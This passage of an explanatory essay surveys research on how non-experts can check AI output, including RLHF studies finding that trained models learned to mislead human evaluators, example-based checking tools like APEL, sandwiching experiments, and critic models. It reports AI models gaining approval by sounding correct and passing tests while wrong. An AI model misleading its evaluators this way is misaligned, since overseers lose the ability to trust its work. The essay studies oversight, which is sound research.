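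Training made the models' errors harder to catch. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct (the false-positive rate) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% for reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programming. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but they are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 60% in both cases. The models barely improved at the tasks. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, and wrong programs were harder to read. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

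Later work has cast doubt on the reading result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that Wen's team had cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model, a program that stands in for human approval, didn't receive the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

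They reran only one version of the reading experiment and didn't repeat the human judging. The version that produced the 24.1-point rise wasn't rerun, but it had the same kinds of fault, so that figure is doubtful too. In the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen's team reply that shortened texts are common in training and that real evaluators often have no time to consult a long document. That may justify using a poorly informed judge, but it doesn't make it normal to train a model on questions it can't answer.

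The programming result looks more reliable. The training setup also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) separately found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, but misleading language, such as weasel words and empty rhetoric, became more common.

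It is still unclear how large the effect is in well-designed training. If a coding model was trained on simple tests like the salon owner's, a few successful bookings are weaker evidence that the whole site works.

### When a working result is enough

Much of this software has low stakes, and checking that it works may be enough. In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, about 65% of non-developers used vibe coding for hobbies or creative projects, and only about 17% used it for production tasks at work. For *Feasibility of AI-Assisted Programming for End-User Development*, Weber (2025) asked engineering students, most with little coding experience, to build an online survey form with AI. Of the 33 who responded, 24 reported having a working form. The most common difficulty was connecting the form to the spreadsheet that stored the answers. Anyone can check that connection by submitting a test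 answer and looking for it in the spreadsheet.

Patient testing can also work for larger projects. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes how a non-developer, who did about 80% of the work, and a developer turned a faulty app of medium complexity into a satisfactory one through repeated testing. Each new version came with an assurance that the code was verified, but the two kept finding errors when they tested it. The paper calls the final app bug-free, but testing can only show that the app works in the cases people tried, which is enough for many purposes.

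Reading and running finished work is enough when the user can see everything that matters about the result, can undo any harm, and would be the main person to suffer from a fault. An app that picks music for the salon meets these conditions, because the owner will hear if it plays the wrong song. A sales analysis doesn't, because a bad price recommendation looks like a good one. The booking site doesn't either, because it holds customers' phone numbers and takes their money, and a leak could harm them without showing on the owner's screen.

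It isn't always obvious which software is low-stakes. The teacher in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* built her school-trips app without expert help, but such an app may well hold children's names and parents' phone numbers. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, even apps with no more than 5,000 lines of code averaged about two vulnerabilities each, though larger apps had more. The researchers advise treating generated apps as prototypes and not casually exposing them to real users. The salon owner could start by using hers as an appointment diary on one computer, without online access or payments.

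## Checking a program through small examples

The salon owner learns something from a trial booking only if a faulty site would handle it differently from a correct one, and she may never think of such a booking. Software can look for one by writing several versions of a program and searching for a small input on which they give different results. It can then show her those results so she can pick the right one without having to read any code.

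*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one program returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another returns 1, 3, 4, because it drops every number that appears more than once. Both programs fit the request, but the person who made it can see at once which result they meant.

People who check AI-written code seldom have a right answer to compare its output with. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of researchers' descriptions of how they checked such code mentioned running it, but only 7.5% mentioned comparing the output with an earlier result.

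### Two students called Alice

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, built APEL, a system that uses disagreements of this kind. Given an English question about a database, a language model proposes several queries in the database language SQL, and people who don't know SQL help find the right one.

One task is to list the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A wrong query lists the first names of all dog owners and of all cat owners, then returns the names on both lists. The right query looks for individual students who own both animals. Even experts find it hard to tell which query is right by reading them. The two queries would also give the same answer in a school where no two pet owners share a first name.

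APEL makes up a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The wrong query returns "Alice", and the right one returns nobody. Anyone who understands the question can see that neither Alice has both pets.

The method has four steps:

1. The model writes many candidate queries. APEL groups those that behave alike and gives each group a prior probability, based on how often the model produced it.
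2. APEL searches for a database that is small enough to read and on which the likeliest candidates disagree.
3. The person sees the question, the database and up to six possible outputs, and picks one output or "none of the above".
4. APEL raises the probability of the candidates that return the chosen output and lowers the probability of the others.

It then goes back to the second step. It stops when one candidate's probability passes 0.9, when it can't find another useful database, or when the person has answered three questions.

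### How much one answer is worth

People make mistakes, so APEL doesn't discard a candidate after one unfavourable answer. It uses Bayes' theorem to adjust the probabilities:

P(program | answer) = P(program) × P(answer | program) / P(answer)

Here P(answer | program) is the chance that the person would give this answer if that program were the right one. Suppose the wrong pets query starts at 0.6 and the right one at 0.4, and a person choosing between "Alice" and "nobody" is right 90% of the time. She picks "nobody":

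P(right query | "nobody") = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

One answer has changed which query the model rates most likely. If a second person independently gives the same answer, the same calculation raises the probability from 0.86 to about 0.98. But if both people misread the question in the same way, the probability of the wrong query will rise just as fast.

APEL also uses the probabilities to decide which database to show. It measures its uncertainty, H, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

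H = −Σ P(program) × log₂ P(program)

Expected information gain = H now − Σ P(answer) × H after that answer

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.97 bits. The person has a 0.42 chance of answering "nobody", which would leave 0.59 bits, and a 0.58 chance of answering "Alice", which would leave 0.36 bits. The average left over is 0.42 × 0.59 + 0.58 × 0.36 ≈ 0.46 bits, so the expected gain from the question is about 0.51 bits. Asking about a database containing one student with a cat and a dog would provide no information, because both queries return that student's name.

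To find a good database, APEL generates many large random ones and keeps the one with the highest expected gain. It then repeatedly deletes a random 5% of the records, trying to preserve the gain. The final database can have at most 30 records. APEL also tries to keep the contents plausible, since a table that puts the United States in Asia confuses people.

Zhong and colleagues first tested the method with a simulated person who always answered correctly. APEL's databases contained an average of 10 records per question in total, compared with 33,295 in the original sample databases. With up to three rounds of small databases, APEL chose the right query for 91% of questions, while the model's first choice was right for 72%. A single round with an original database was more accurate than a single round with a small one (86% against 81%), but the original databases were too large for a person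 to read through.

### Eleven students and 240 questions

For the human test, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who weren't studying computer science and had never used SQL. After a 12-minute video, the students worked on 240 questions from Spider, a standard collection in which database experts had paired English questions with SQL queries. On average, 2.5 students worked on each question, and each student saw about two databases per question, with about eight records in each database.

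| Difficulty of the question | Model's first choice | Students using APEL | Original experts | Right query among the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 78% | 83% | 93% | 91% |
| Medium | 65% | 80% | 78% | 91% |
| Hard | 43% | 73% | 63% | 92% |
| Extra hard | 36% | 47% | 50% | 69% |
| All | 59% | 75% | 75% | 88% |

The model was Codex, which OpenAI released in 2021. The deference baseline is to accept Codex's first choice, and the students beat it by 16 percentage points without reading any SQL.

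Individually, the students picked the right output only 72% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues relied on one randomly chosen student per question, and discarded every query that conflicted with that student's answers, accuracy fell to 67%. On easy questions it was 75%, slightly below the deference baseline. The full method did better because it combined several students' answers and estimated how often each student was wrong.

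The salon owner has no such group to correct her mistakes. But she knows what she meant, while the students had to interpret other people's questions. One question was how many friends Kyle has, which is unclear if the database contains two students called Kyle. Some students wasted a lot of time guessing how to handle such questions. If the question had been their own, the example would have shown them something they needed to decide.

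The students' tie with the experts also needs some qualification, since the experts had written their queries without a model's suggestions. In addition, two of the researchers used APEL to produce the answer key, and corrected 61 of the experts' 240 queries in the process. This could favour APEL, although the researchers kept the original query whenever a question was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the changes. Small examples can expose some of the experts' mistakes. For "Who is the youngest person?", their query returned only one name even if two people tied for youngest.

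A current model's first choice would be right more often than Codex's, leaving the students less to correct, so the 16-point gain may not carry over. Some students also found the work boring, and a few databases required them to add numbers such as 170,115 and 50,456. A tool that asks such questions about every feature of a website would soon lose its user's attention.

### Questions that people can answer

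Later experiments suggest that the form of the question matters a lot. TiCoder, developed at about the same time as APEL, shows the user an input with a proposed output and asks whether the output is right. In simulations, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) found that TiCoder needed an average of 1.5 to 1.7 such questions to reach an example that matched the user's intent.

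*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 people who knew Python. They had to find the correct program, if there was one, among up to five AI suggestions. They succeeded 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time when they first approved or rejected two examples. When they had to supply the outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than no help.

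A question can also cover a whole class of inputs. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents Socrates, a tool that lets users choose how a program should handle such a class. If a table has several rows for the same user, for instance, the program could return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row. Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give the right output for a particular input, such as a table or a crowded photo. APEL isn't directly comparable, because it lets people choose an output instead of producing one. But both experiments suggest that people judge options more reliably than they work out answers.

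Other database tools also choose their questions by expected information gain, including the one in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025). *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) adds a visual display of the possible interpretations. In a study with 12 people, it helped participants notice interpretations of their own questions that they hadn't anticipated.

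There is still little evidence about non-programmers, since everyone in the TiCoder and Socrates experiments could program. Spreadsheet users would be an obvious group to study. *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes testing whether they get better formulas from AI if they write down the expected results first, but it is a research plan with no results yet.

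### When every candidate is wrong

APEL can't choose a program that the model never wrote. In the human study, the right query was missing from the candidates for 12% of questions. A person can answer "none of the above", but that doesn't produce a better query.

The problem is harder to notice when the model writes the same wrong program every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a request for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the person who wrote the task wanted the largest whole number. Because all the versions gave the same answers, a system that looks for disagreements between them would not have asked the user anything.

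Richter and Papadakis tested three models on short Python tasks whose descriptions other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. For 23% to 55% of these tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten versions of the program behaved alike and were wrong. With the original descriptions, this happened for about one task in ten. The planted flaws, especially the contradictions, may be worse than those in ordinary requests. Writing more versions helps, but Richter and Papadakis estimate that it would take about 300 to cut the risk of missing an interpretation below 1%. APEL may have had less of this problem because it drew about 4,000 samples per question from 200 differently worded prompts.

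Another solution is to create the disagreement on purpose. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) has a model list the points that a request leaves open, then write two programs that differ on one of them. The system runs both on the same input to confirm that their results differ, and the person chooses between the results. Suppose the salon owner says that regulars don't pay a deposit. One program could count anyone with three visits as a regular, and another could require three visits in the past year. The system would show her a customer who came three times in 2023 and never returned, and ask whether the site should charge him a deposit.

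Her choice then becomes a permanent test for later versions of the site. Ordinary tests often miss such points. AI models wrote 600 sets of tests for Mitsui's tasks, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that could tell the two readings apart. Mitsui's method found an input that separated them for 92.5% of 40 tasks, and it captured the intended decision for 85% of tasks with one model and 90% with another. But Mitsui didn't try the method on people, who might tire of the questions. When a model listed the open points in a request, it typically named seven, and only 17.3% of the listed points concerned the one Mitsui had planted.

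The model also has to recognise that a point is open. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) reports that models good at writing code aren't necessarily good at clarifying what the user wants.

### What the outputs leave out

Two programs can give the same output on every example a person sees and still differ on others. Barnaby and colleagues compared Socrates with earlier methods that stop asking the user questions once the remaining programs give the same outputs on a fixed set of inputs. On tasks involving tables and other structured data, the earlier methods chose the wrong program almost a quarter of the time, even though a simulated user answered every question correctly. Socrates, which reasons about whole classes of inputs, found the right program in all 157 of its test tasks. In those tests, though, the user also made no mistakes, and the list of candidates always included the right program.

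Some differences between programs never affect the output. Zhong and colleagues point out that APEL can't choose between two queries that return the same results at different speeds. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) proves that examples are sometimes not enough to reach the program a person wants. If a program contains an unwanted step that doesn't change the result, no example can rule it out. In the paper's study with 32 developers, several became extremely frustrated when they couldn't get rid of such a step.

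Examples can also miss security flaws and side effects. Two versions of the booking site may both list Tuesday's free slots correctly, while one of them leaves the customer list open to strangers or sends every reminder twice. The owner would spot the duplicates if the tool showed reminders as part of the output, but someone has to think of including them. Nor can examples show that the site always handles simultaneous bookings correctly, because it could get them right on one run and wrong on the next.

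The method also depends on the person knowing the right output. She knows it if the example concerns her own cancellation policy. But a marketer checking a sales forecast may not know it, even for a small table, because she'd need to know what the statistical method should produce.

### Checking the program in plain language

Yuan, Lu and colleagues consider examples too limited for these reasons, and ask users to check a readable version of the program itself (*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, 2026). After a model writes the code, their system translates it into a restricted form of English, mostly using fixed rules. A model translates the parts that the rules can't handle, mainly calls to software libraries.

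The system then links each requirement in the user's request to the matching lines of the translation. A model checks for steps that are missing, unrequested or different from what the user asked for. The user sees each suspicious line with a question about it, and can accept a suggested change, keep the line or write a comment. The system repairs the code accordingly. Once the user approves the translation, automatic tools check that the code satisfies the properties stated in the translation and uses the libraries correctly.

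On the booking site, the system might highlight the line "If customer_visits ≥ 3, deposit = 0" and prompt the owner to decide whether old visits should count. She could then find the fault in how the rule treats regulars without seeing an example, but she would have to work out the rule's consequences herself.

The fixed rules are meant to prevent mismatches between the explanation and the code, which a reader of an ordinary AI explanation can't detect. Yuan and colleagues relied on these rules and didn't separately measure how faithful the translations were. They also examined 394 faults in code by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and experienced programmers judged that a reader could recognise about 82% of them from the translation. This shows that those faults were visible in the text, but a layperson might still miss them.

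Verifiable Literate Programming raised the share of programs that passed all their tests. Depending on the model and the set of tasks, the share was between 28.7% and 73.2% without it and between 65.4% and 93.5% with it. The users were simulated by language models with access to a correct solution, so they could answer questions about details that a real user might never have considered.

The test with real users involved eight people, half of them with little programming experience, and eight tasks that the AI had initially got wrong. Their success rate was between those of simulated users with the two models, and they rated the method above three alternatives for finding problems and understanding the code. But the four less experienced people used it on only two tasks each, too few to show how well non-programmers can do with it.

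Checking a program through small examples can also take a lot of work. With GPT-5.4, the system asked about nine questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task. Only 55% to 66% of its questions led to a change in the code. On the finance tasks, many errors remained because finding them required specialist knowledge that the model lacked. In one of the general tasks, the tests required the program to record deleted files with a particular logging tool, but the request didn't mention the tool, so the system had no reason to ask about it.

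## Testing whether an overseer improves the result

The students who chose database queries from small examples beat the deference baseline, while people in the Oxford medical trial fell short of it. Asking participants how carefully they had checked wouldn't have revealed either result. Researchers need to compare people's final answers with the AI's on questions with known answers.

### Sandwiching

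Scalable oversight is meant for cases where nobody can be sure of the answer, which makes it hard to test against known answers. Ajeya Cotra (2021) suggested a way round this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers can pick a model that is better at a task than one group of people but worse than another, so its ability is "sandwiched" between theirs. They then try to help the less capable group reach the judgements that the more capable group would have made.

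Cotra's main example was health advice from GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. It had absorbed far more about illness than the average Reddit user knows, but it tended to imitate a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned her proposal into an experimental design with three roles:

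- The non-experts want good health advice but know little medicine. They can question, prompt or train the model however they like, but they can't consult doctors or anything doctors have written.
- The model has most of the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it reliably.
- The experts, in this case doctors, stay away until the non-experts are satisfied, and then judge the advice.

If a doctor helped halfway through, the experiment would no longer show what non-experts can do without one. The aim is to find methods that people could later trust in fields where no expert is good enough to check the result.

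It is uncertain whether methods would carry over that far. Cotra tentatively assumes that a method that helps people of different abilities in several subjects will probably keep working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. One commenter on her post was less hopeful, because business owners have faced the same problem with their lawyers for centuries. The owner knows what she wants from a contract and the lawyer knows the law, but the commenter would still expect an owner with legal expertise to get a much better contract.

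### When a check beats deference

To see whether an overseer's checking helps, researchers have to compare her score with the deference baseline, which is the score she would get by always copying the model's answers. Comparing her score with what she would have scored without the model isn't enough, because if the model knows more than she does, she can raise her score just by copying it.

For yes-or-no questions, a little algebra shows when a check beats this baseline. Suppose the model is right with probability p, and the overseer accepts or rejects each answer. If she rejects a "yes", her answer is "no". She wrongly rejects a share f of the model's correct answers and catches a share c of its wrong ones. Her final answer is right if she accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one:

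Accuracy with the check = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Without the check, accuracy is p. The gain from checking is the difference:

Gain = (1 − p)c − pf

So the check helps only if (1 − p)c > pf.

Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 750 right. If the overseer rejects 10% of the correct answers, she spoils 75 of them. To improve the result, she has to catch more than 75 of the 250 wrong answers, which is more than 30%. If a better model gets 950 right, rejecting 10% of those spoils 95, and there are only 50 wrong answers to catch, so she would make the result worse even if she caught them all. If she catches 60% of the wrong answers, which is 30, she improves the result only if she spoils fewer than 30 of the 950 correct ones, or less than about 3.2%.

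| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers she must catch if she rejects 10% of correct ones | Correct answers she can afford to reject if she catches 60% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 10% | Less than 60% |
| 75% | More than 30% | Less than 20% |
| 90% | More than 90% | Less than 6.7% |
| 95% | Impossible | Less than 3.2% |
| 99% | Impossible | Less than 0.6% |

A better model therefore makes it harder for a non-expert overseer to improve the result, even if she is as perceptive as before. She may also catch a smaller share of the errors, because the remaining ones are likely to be less obvious. If she is suspicious of every answer and rejects right and wrong ones equally often, she lowers the score whenever the model is right more than half the time.

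Better models also make an overseer harder to test. A model that is right 95% of the time will make only about five errors on 100 questions, too few to show what share of them she catches. Researchers have to use harder questions or plant some errors. On tasks with more than two possible answers, c should count only the errors she corrects, because spotting an error doesn't tell her which answer is right.

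The condition changes if some mistakes do more harm than others. If a missed error does harm M and a false alarm does harm A, the check is worthwhile when (1 − p)cM > pfA. Suppose an AI tells the salon owner that each change to her booking site is safe, and it is right 95% of the time. She catches 60% of the faulty changes but also doubts 20% of the sound ones. Her judgements are right only 79% of the time, far below the 95% she would get by always accepting the AI's answer. But if a false alarm wastes £50 of a developer's time and a missed fault costs £1,000 more than one she catches, her checks save an average of £30 per change and cost £9.50 in false alarms. They are then worth making if they don't take her long. False alarms can also be the more harmful mistake, as when a patient rejects correct advice to go to hospital.

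### Answering what you know

Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to try a version of sandwiching, and their results were encouraging. They gave people multiple-choice questions and a chat assistant that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

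| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |

On both tasks, people with the model beat the deference baseline by about ten percentage points. However, the experiment was small, with five participants per task, and the researchers dropped one from each group for doing too well without help. It also left out some of what makes oversight hard. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the right answer after every question, which a real overseer wouldn't. Using the model also made people overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, which was higher than their accuracy.

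Participants thought it helped to cross-examine the model. They asked it for facts before asking for an answer, put each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the chat to see whether it would contradict itself. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in the transcripts that longer conversations were associated with worse results on MMLU. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain came from a simple strategy, in which participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

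This strategy can work well. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the other 60. Alone, she would get about 55 right. If the model is right 65% of the time, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't, she can answer her 40 and copy the model on the rest, which gives her 40 + 39 = 79. She would score higher than Bowman's participants did, even though she hasn't examined any of the model's arguments. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people and models tend to find the same questions easy.

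This person is a useful overseer if meaningful oversight is defined as getting better results than deferring to the model. But she is useful only because she knows things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

The reanalysis doesn't show that cross-examination was useless, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. The strategy also can't explain the gain on QuALITY, where nobody knew the stories beforehand. On that task, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story, which is a real check that takes no special knowledge.

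### Two tests on unfamiliar subjects

For its next two experiments, Recchia's team chose subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model would be right on 75% of them, and told participants that it was usually but not always right.

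In the chat experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each with the help of GPT-3.5. The researchers taught them the cross-examination techniques from Bowman's study. Half of them also saw the model's arguments for each of the two answers before chatting. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the detailed results. Chatting with the AI raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its answers. Those who hadn't seen the two arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model. Those who had seen them scored 73%, not significantly better than the other group.

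The published figures allow a rough estimate of where the participants went wrong. Each participant had exactly one question that the model had answered wrongly, 192 in all. They got 72 of these right, so they caught 37.5% of the model's errors. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 18% of the other questions wrong. At that rate, they would have had to catch more than 53% of the model's errors to do better than accepting every model answer.

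Even 37.5% is a generous figure, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had given the right answer during the chat. But in another 40, the participant had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't expose a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people. Seeing both arguments seemed to help when the model was wrong, but this came from an exploratory analysis.

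### Research that made people more confident

In the chat experiment, people had about seven minutes per question and no outside sources. For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the UK, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 per question. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI chatbots, and gave a final estimate.

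Half of them also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. One task was to choose between two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed by a single word. GPT-4 translated one word as "cry" and the other as "scream", and its research questions included looking up both.

People with the research questions were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting GPT-4's answers without research. Among the first 67 participants, the research questions seemed to do slight harm, but this didn't recur among the other 39, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

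More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. One, who found a legal question hard to follow, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided."

Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. The two can reinforce each other, because someone who starts out trusting the AI may count every page that agrees with any part of its answer as further support.

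Finding no contradiction justifies confidence only if the person would have recognised one. A layperson searching for the rules on hearsay may read the decisive exception without realising that it applies. The participants could partly tell good answers from bad, since they moved less towards the model's answers when these were wrong. Bias may not be the whole explanation, because online sources could be misleading on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

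A further ten people answered the questions using only web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may bring people's scores closer to the AI's, which would help weak researchers but hold back strong ones, though a group of ten is only weak evidence for this.

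Recchia's team write in the published paper's summary that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly". They tested only simple kinds of help on questions with two possible answers, and expert judges or easier questions might give different results. The main experiment was also designed to detect an improvement of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one.

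Their main recommendation is that researchers compare new methods with always accepting a model's own best answer. Many debate experiments use a comparison that is easier to beat, an AI adviser that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, because always accepting its answer scores only 50%.

### Hundreds of other experiments

Research on people working with AI shows a similar pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare different tasks, they expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

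The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
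| Identifying birds in photos | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also know better when to trust the AI. For example, someone who can recognise a bird will catch more of the AI's wrong answers and reject fewer of its correct ones, both of which improve the result. This is a problem for non-experts, who by definition oversee tasks they aren't good at.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new studies of generative AI and adds them to a running analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its results as of October 2026, from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Few of the experiments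 tested the AI by itself, so the second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, and most of this research can't show whether people would have done better by deferring to the AI.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think this view is too pessimistic. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Where the AI explained its answers, teams with feedback tended to outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = 0.30), while teams without feedback did worse than that baseline (g = −0.31). The estimate for teams with feedback is uncertain, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally,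 so they may have differed in other ways.

Feedback also requires the right answers, which a non-expert overseer usually lacks. She could practise on cases that experts have already settled, but it isn't clear how much she would learn. Bowman's participants saw the answer after every question, and their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work.

### Checking only the doubtful answers

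Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found that people can improve on a stronger AI by judging only the cases it is unsure about. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, used 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine ran 50 times on each sentence to judge whether it was accurate. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave the most common verdict.

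The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while individual people were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of several people. Using the majority verdict for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The algebra helps explain why this works. Across all the sentences, the AI gave about seven correct verdicts for every wrong one, so a person checking them all could reject very few of the correct ones and still improve the result. Among the doubtful sentences, it gave only about 1.5 correct verdicts for every wrong one, so the person could mistakenly reject a much larger share of the correct ones and still improve the result.

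Giving raters the AI's search results and quotations raised the combined accuracy further, to 91.3%. When raters also saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. This supports Recchia's concern about people knowing the model's answer. But even the search results and quotations stopped helping as the raters gained practice.

Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be a little smaller on new ones. The method also relies on the AI's confidence being low when it is wrong. By these figures, the fact-checker made about 236 mistakes, but only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The rest, more than half, were in high-confidence sentences, which nobody would have checked.

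## Getting help from other AI models

A salon owner who can't read code can have one AI model build her booking site and ask a second to check it. The second model could list faults, look up the facts behind a claim, argue against the first model, or watch her conversation with it and warn her if something seems wrong. She still makes the decision, but the question she has to answer ought to be easier. For example, she could judge whether a particular objection to the payment code is sound instead of having to work out for herself whether the code is safe, which is beyond her.

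The help is worthwhile only if the new question really is easier and her answers beat the deference baseline.

### Critics that point out faults

A critic is a model that reads another model's output and lists what is wrong with it. The owner then only has to decide whether each listed fault is real. She can test a claim that any password opens the staff page by entering a wrong one, but she has no easy way to test a claim that the site checks whether a slot is free and books it in two separate steps.

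In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to critique code. They paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to record each one, which made it possible to check whether a critique had found them. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than programmers paid to review the code, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece.

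Critics also invent faults. When programmers edited CriticGPT's list, the result contained fewer invented faults than the original and about as many real ones. The programmers improved the list mostly by removing invented faults, which they first had to recognise, and the study doesn't show whether a layperson could do the same.

Even specialists can lack the expertise to check an AI's criticism. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including reviews by AI. One scientist wrote the same comment about three of Gemini 3.0's criticisms of a paper, saying they were not an expert in the analysis but "this critique seems reasonable", though a wrong criticism can also seem reasonable to someone without that expertise.

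If a critique is hard to judge, a critique of that critique might help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this on 32 people with bachelor's degrees, using exam questions that most of them found too hard. On the maths questions, they were right 43.8% of the time on their own, while the larger of two Qwen models was right 63.3% of the time. People who compared two of the model's answers scored 68.8%. When they also saw two AI critiques of those answers, they scored 70.3%, and with a further layer of critiques, 65.6%. People with this help beat the model, but nearly all their gain came from comparing two answers. The first layer of critiques led to one more correct judgement out of 64, and the next layer led to three fewer.

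### Fact-checking assistants

A fact-checking assistant searches for evidence about a claim. The person still has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, but that depends more on careful reading than on prior knowledge.

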